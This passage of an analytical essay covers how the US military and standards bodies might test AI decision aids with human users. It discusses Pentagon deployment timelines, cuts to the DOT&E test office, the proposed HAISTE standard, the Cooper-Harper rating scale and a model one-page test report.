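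So far, the Pentagon has been slower than the memo's target. It announced in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. In June, ChatGPT was expected in early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026), but both products arrived on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who still described this as "wartime speed". Adding a supplier for the first time probably takes longer than updating its model, so later updates may come closer to the target.

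Security authorisation can delay release, as can testing with users. Courtney reports that authorisation alone routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. He proposes three levels of review. Low-risk tools such as chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for work such as logistics and intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's certification. Weapons and targeting systems would need a full assurance case.

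Matching the effort to the risk is sensible, but the levels depend on what a system is called. The vehicle aid would get 15 days as an intelligence analysis aid, but it stops being one when a commander uses its labels to choose targets. The 72-hour check would consist of security scans and performance benchmarks, so it wouldn't involve users. A better rule would set the level by the worst that could happen if a user accepts a wrong answer.

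Congress is also considering faster procedures. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the CDAO set up a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. It would also require rules for the "rapid revalidation" of AI that influences decisions about the use of force, and a programme for reporting AI incidents. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not voted on its own by mid-September, according to Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

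### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the office that would normally insist on operational testing, has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. Under *10 U.S.C. § 139*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for removing one. The case for this independence is that the people who build and buy a weapon have reasons to want it to pass. The director reports to both the secretary and Congress, so a programme manager can't simply suppress an unwelcome result.

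In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic members of the armed services committees said the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to support the decision by August 2026, and asked it to provide one.

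Counts of the earlier staff differ. The letter cites a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military personnel worked there. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 to 173. Even using the lower count of earlier staff, the number of programmes per civilian still rose from about three to nearly six. GAO notes that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not fully explain the drop.

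In June 2026, GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests, though they had streamlined some processes. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and the end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also worried that the services could avoid some operational tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. Only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to the letter. These accounts come partly from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, but the lost posts and the interrupted data access are documented.

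DOT&E itself presents speed and independence as compatible. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports combining contractor, developmental and operational testing to avoid duplication, and describes the office as still objective and independent. It also calls for better measurement of users' workload, fatigue and frustration. Combined testing could save time, but someone independent still has to check the contractor's data, and that takes staff with the right expertise. The office took its annual reports off its website, and POGO has since put copies online.

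Congress has resisted some of the cuts. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, the letter notes. It also requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain teams that attack systems during operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

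### What testers can repeat in 30 days

Thirty days is enough for a useful retest if the preparation is already complete. The army unit would need its withheld images, test scripts and a list of available analysts ready before the new version appears. It could also ask the supplier for access before the public release, which would give testers more time without moving the deadline. A retest of the vehicle aid might follow this schedule:

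| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Run the withheld images, count changed labels and repeat the automated failure trials |
| 4–7 | Inject faults and run the six combinations of conditions |
| 8–16 | Compare the old and new versions in a crossover trial with 12 analysts |
| 17–22 | Run simulated shifts in which the aid fails without warning |
| 23–30 | Independent evaluators update the assurance case, and the responsible official decides |

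In the crossover trial, each analyst labels 200 images with the old version and 200 different ones with the new version, which takes just over three hours. Because the images are different, the trial doesn't need a washout period. The margin of error would be about 3.5 points, as in the earlier crossover example, so the trial could easily miss a drop of 2 points.

Some questions take longer than 30 days to answer, however well the unit prepares. Analysts take months to develop new habits or lose old skills, and tests with real snow have to wait for winter. A new task also needs a new baseline. If suppliers release new models every few weeks, no single version may stay in use long enough to measure its long-term effects. The unit can still measure its analysts' unaided skill across versions, because that test doesn't involve the model.

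The official could therefore approve the new version in stages. For the first month, a quarter of the analysts would use it within the old limits while the rest kept the old version. Auditors would check 800 of the new version's cases a week instead of 200. This would take about 27 hours but give a 95% chance of detecting a fall to 80% in the first week. The approval would lapse after 90 days unless the official signed it again.

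## What a common standard would have to settle

The army unit made up every figure in its requirement, from the 5-point gain to the 10-point limit on how much the aid could mislead analysts. A second unit buying the same aid could define the measures differently, run a different trial, and get results that nobody could compare with the first unit's. A common standard would settle some of these choices for everyone. It could fix the terms, test methods, report format or pass marks.

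A common standard would have to define its terms, because vendors can use one word for different quantities, such as the broad and narrow rates of over-reliance. Suppose two vendors each test an aid on 100 cases that its AI gets wrong. The first reports a broad rate of 40%. The second reports a narrow rate of 30%, because users gave up 15 of their 50 right first answers. If users also stayed wrong in the other 50 cases, the second aid's broad rate is 65%, but it looks safer than the first because its reported rate is lower.

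A common standard could specify the test method, for example by requiring testers to introduce faults without warning the operators. It could instead let testers choose their own method and require them to describe it in a standard report. Pass marks are the hardest to standardize, because the acceptable number of mistakes depends on how much harm they do.

### HAISTE

In August 2025, HFES, the society behind the human readiness levels, proposed a standard on Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE). Its announcement, *Proposed Standard* (2025), lists three concerns for testers: how the AI behaves and whether people can use it to accomplish their goals; whether people notice when the AI is wrong and react appropriately; and whether working with AI changes people's performance in unintended ways. For the vehicle-labelling aid, testers would check whether analysts label more images correctly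 with it, whether they catch its wrong labels, and whether they lose the ability to work without it.

HAISTE would cover AI systems that use hand-written rules, machine learning or both, at work and elsewhere, whether the risk is high or low. It could therefore include the chatbots that fall outside the Pentagon's manual. It would also cover deliberate misinformation and people who never chose to use the AI, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car. HFES excludes verification and validation of the AI alone, software security, privacy, legal compliance, and wider ethical questions such as effects on employment.

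This is a lot for one document to cover, because a single test method is unlikely to suit both an analyst, who can train for a month before a trial, and a pedestrian, who gets no training.

HFES expects the standard to have sections on types of human-AI error, operating conditions, requirements, test environments, scenarios, methods and metrics, training, design, and how to spread testing across the human readiness levels. The list has no section on reporting results or on pass marks, although either could appear under another heading. HFES calls the document an "industry guidance standard", so it would probably recommend tests without requiring them.

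A working group that started in October 2024 has been preparing an outline. Its 12 members come from the Department of Defense, industry and universities, and some are from outside the United States. To turn the result into an American National Standard, HFES must show consensus under its *Procedures for Canvass* (2024). It must consult organisations and people with a direct interest in the subject, and no single interest group may dominate. Applications to take part were due by 4 September 2025. In June 2026, HFES still described HAISTE as a proposal and gave no date for a draft.

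HFES has a stake in such tests, since its members include the specialists who would run them. In *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025), it told the government that successful AI adoption depends heavily on users' trust, and that user-centred design is good business. But other researchers have noticed the same gap. Singh and Szajnfarber point out that testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of equipment and neglected how it works with its operators.

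### The case for and against

A standard would help buyers specify what they want. When the Wright brothers tried to sell an aeroplane to the US government, the specification called for one simple enough for intelligent men to master "within a reasonable length of time". Harper and Cooper, in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, a 1984 lecture, explain that this vague wording led to different interpretations and set a pattern of disputes between buyers and sellers. A contract that asks for "appropriate human oversight" of an AI is also vague. With a standard, the buyer could name a defined test and the numbers the system must meet.

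With a common standard, testers would not have to devise new measures for each project, and they could pool their results. A crossover trial with 12 analysts had a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If ten similar units ran the same trial on the same version of the aid, the combined result would have a margin of about 1 point, small enough to detect a 2-point drop that any one unit could easily miss.

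The case against a detailed standard is that tasks differ too much for one test, that models change faster than committees work, and that vendors will tune their products to any test they know in advance. Some of these concerns motivated the comments that several groups filed in September 2025 on NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*. The groups were commenting on a general framework for testing AI, not on HAISTE.

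Business groups liked NIST's decision not to prescribe methods. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives whose members include many leading AI developers, praised the "flexibility to design TEVV techniques tailored to specific systems and use cases". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, welcomed the prospect of "voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise". Companies know their own systems best, but they would have to pay for compulsory tests and might fail them.

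The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI, called rigorous testing "essential for building trust in AI systems". In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it offered to draw on its member firms' existing consensus. Starting from that consensus would save time but could favour tests the firms already run.

Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than 2 million public AI models, wrote that "AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV". Its examples of other approaches include exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. A compulsory test for every model would be a heavy burden on the company and the volunteers who publish on its site. But the company's point is sound, because a fixed test can't reveal the surprises that an unscripted session might.

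Other groups represent people who use AI at work or have to live with its decisions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 US organisations, wrote in its *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025) that it wants AI "developed and deployed in ways that protect civil rights". Flexibility can undermine that goal, because a vendor that designs its own test can report one average for everybody without showing that the system works badly for a particular group. The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, also filed *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025). A radiologist choosing between three products would gain more from comparable results than the companies selling them would.

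Standards committees are slow. HFES's *Technical Standards* includes an update to a 2007 standard on computer workstations, but that is a poor guide to AI because people's bodies change slowly and there was no hurry. HFES took only about two years to produce the human readiness levels, but AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. Volunteers have also spent several years on a recommended practice for studies of people working with robots (Bagchi, 2026, *Call for Reviewers*). The draft should run to 65 or 70 pages, with chapters on measures and reporting, and the group planned to submit it to the IEEE, an engineering association, in 2026.

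### How pilots rate an aircraft

Aircraft testers solved a similar problem with the Cooper-Harper scale, which rates how an aircraft handles. At first, researchers and manufacturers each had their own scales. George Cooper, of what is now NASA's Ames Research Center, introduced the first widely used one in 1957, and Robert Harper's employer, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed another. The two men tried out a joint version in 1966. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) contains the version that testers still use.

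Measuring how accurately a pilot flies isn't enough to judge an aircraft. A good pilot can compensate for a bad aircraft and achieve almost the same result, but has less attention left for everything else. Suppose a pilot lands two aircraft on the same spot, one with hardly any corrections and the other with constant corrections all the way down. A record of the touchdown points would not show the difference.

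Before the test, pilots and engineers agree on the task, the conditions, and what counts as "desired" and "adequate" performance. For a landing, they might mark a small rectangle on the runway for desired performance and a larger one for adequate. After flying the task, the pilot answers up to three questions.

| Question | Rating if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable? | 10 |
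| Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? | 7, 8 or 9 |
| Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? | 4, 5 or 6 |

A pilot who answers yes to all three chooses 1, 2 or 3. Short descriptions separate the ratings within each group. If the pilot can land in the small rectangle with moderate effort, the aircraft gets a 4. If landing there takes more effort, Harper and Cooper recommend a 5. The pilot also has to comment on the difficulties, because the designer can't tell from a 5 alone what to fix.

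The numbers show only an order, so averaging them can mislead. If one pilot gives an aircraft a 2 and another gives it an 8, the average of 5 suggests the aircraft is tolerable, even though the second pilot rejected it.

Cooper and Harper defined their terms, partly because some words had different connotations in the United States, England and France. They also supplied a briefing guide for recording the task, the conditions and the limits of the simulator. But they left the choice of task to each test programme and set no pass mark. In one test of landing approaches, an airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 or 6, which meant they were acceptable for the job. He later said that his airline would refuse anything worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper saw no contradiction, because a buyer must also consider the price and the alternatives.

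### Testing the arguments against this precedent

The scale is a good answer to the objection that tasks differ too much. Testers can ask the same three questions about a landing and about refuelling in the air, because the performance limits come from the task. However, a rating of 4 means little without a description of what the pilot was doing.

The scale also weakens the objection about slow committees. It has outlasted several generations of aircraft because its questions don't depend on how the controls work. Criteria for particular technical characteristics became outdated sooner, and Harper and Cooper reported in 1984 that these criteria had not kept pace with electronic flight controls. Delays in these controls seem to have caused serious and sometimes dangerous oscillations in aircraft such as the YF-16 and the Space Shuttle, and analysis and ground simulators had failed to predict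 them. A standard for AI would probably last longer if it required testers to measure how often users catch the AI's errors than if it set limits for one type of model.

Testers were also able to start with an imperfect scale. They used the 1957 version for years and found its faults, such as mixing normal flight with emergencies in a way that confused some pilots.

A common scale didn't stop pilots from influencing the results. Harper and Cooper warn that pilots may favour a design, want to be chosen for a mission, or give good ratings to look more skilful. They recommend hiding the aircraft's technical settings from the pilot and repeating some configurations unannounced. Ratings should normally vary by less than one point, and larger differences suggest a problem with the experiment. AI testers can likewise use withheld images and unannounced repeats.

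By 1984 use of the scale was nearly universal, but few people knew the 1969 report that explained how to use it. If a standard gave buyers of AI a single score to compare, they could make the same mistake by ignoring the conditions under which it was obtained.

The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because a pilot can feel that an aircraft handles badly, but an analyst who accepts a wrong label usually doesn't notice the mistake. Following the AI takes little effort, so the analysts it misled most might give the vehicle aid a 1. Harper and Cooper quote a chief test pilot's rule that "the pilot is always right", but that rule doesn't hold for users of AI. Testers of AI need cases with known answers as well as users' opinions.

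### A scale for aircraft with AI

Robert Joslin, a former military and Federal Aviation Administration test pilot, argued in *Artificial Intelligence—Trust But Verify* (Defense Acquisition, 2025) that nobody had yet developed a rating scale for aircraft with AI. He pointed out that existing scales rate the person and machine together, so the results depend partly on the pilot's skill and judgement. They were not designed to show whether an AI can do a pilot's job as well as a pilot. Regulations also lack many of the terms that such tests need. According to Joslin, certifying new technology takes too long when no standards exist, and a clear process would shorten negotiations between manufacturers and regulators.

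Some older scales remain useful. Pilots use the Bedford workload scale, which adapts the Cooper-Harper questions, to rate their spare capacity, and they can do the same when flying with AI. But *Automation Enabled Pilot (AEP) Series*, a presentation of NASA research, describes aircraft automation as developing faster than the methods for assuring its safety.

Joslin proposes a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale. The tester first records whether the pilot had to step in. If so, the rating depends on whether the flight could continue normally, whether anyone was in danger, and whether the pilot could follow an existing procedure or had to improvise. Using an existing procedure in normal conditions gets a 1, and improvising in an emergency gets a 6. In Defense Acquisition, Joslin adds that testers should check whether each intervention was justified.

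Because this scale records only what pilots do, it can make an AI look better when its errors are harder to notice. Suppose two AIs each make ten equally serious errors, and pilots catch nine of the first AI's errors but only three of the second's. The first AI gets nine bad ratings and the second gets three, even though pilots missed seven of the second AI's errors. Testers would need to record missed errors separately, and HAISTE's concern with detecting the AI's mistakes could lead them to do so.

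### What a report could include now

A committee could agree on the form of a report long before it agreed on a test, because good testers already collect most of the information a report would need. That information could also go in NIST's templates for documenting data and models. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) asks reviewers how to add test results to the templates and which parts should be required.

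A minimal report on people working with AI could fit on one page. The example uses the vehicle aid's second trial, with some invented details.

| Item | What testers report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Results for people alone and the AI alone on equally difficult cases, plus any earlier system | Analysts alone: 320 of 400 right; AI alone: 340 of 400; no earlier aid |
| Users | How many, how testers chose them, their experience and training, and who dropped out | 12 analysts picked at random, four with under a year's experience; normal training; no dropouts |
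| Conditions | Setting, time limits, types of case and share of AI errors | Stored images without snow; no radio traffic or deadlines; AI wrong on 15% |
| Results where the AI was right | Counts with and without the AI | With the aid: 309 of 340; without it: 280 |
| Results where the AI was wrong | Counts with and without the AI | With the aid: 35 of 60; without it: 40 |
| Version | Model, screen and instructions, and any changes during the trial | Version 2; picture appears three seconds before the label; no changes |

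Splitting the results by whether the AI was right lets other buyers estimate how the aid would work for them. Analysts scored 86% in the trials with each version of the vehicle aid. Suppose another unit has harder images, and the AI is right on only 70% of them. If its analysts behaved like those in the trials, they would score about 77% with the first version, 81% with the second and 78% with no aid. The unit could not have learned from the overall score of 86% that its analysts might do worse with the first version than with no aid.

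The test report should also explain how testers established the right answers. If a supplier won't reveal the model version, testers can at least give the product's name and the dates of the trial.

A vendor could fill in every row truthfully and still mislead a buyer by reporting only successful trials. If it ran five trials of a useless aid, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, at least one would look successful 23% of the time. The report should therefore list every trial of that version, including any that failed or stopped early.

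Each buyer would still have to choose a pass mark. But once many buyers had published results in the same form, they could see what gains were typical and how often users caught the AI's errors. Military aviation went through a similar process. Testers spent 12 years rating aircraft with earlier versions of the Cooper-Harper scale before the 1969 military specification for flying qualities used the scale to define levels of quality.
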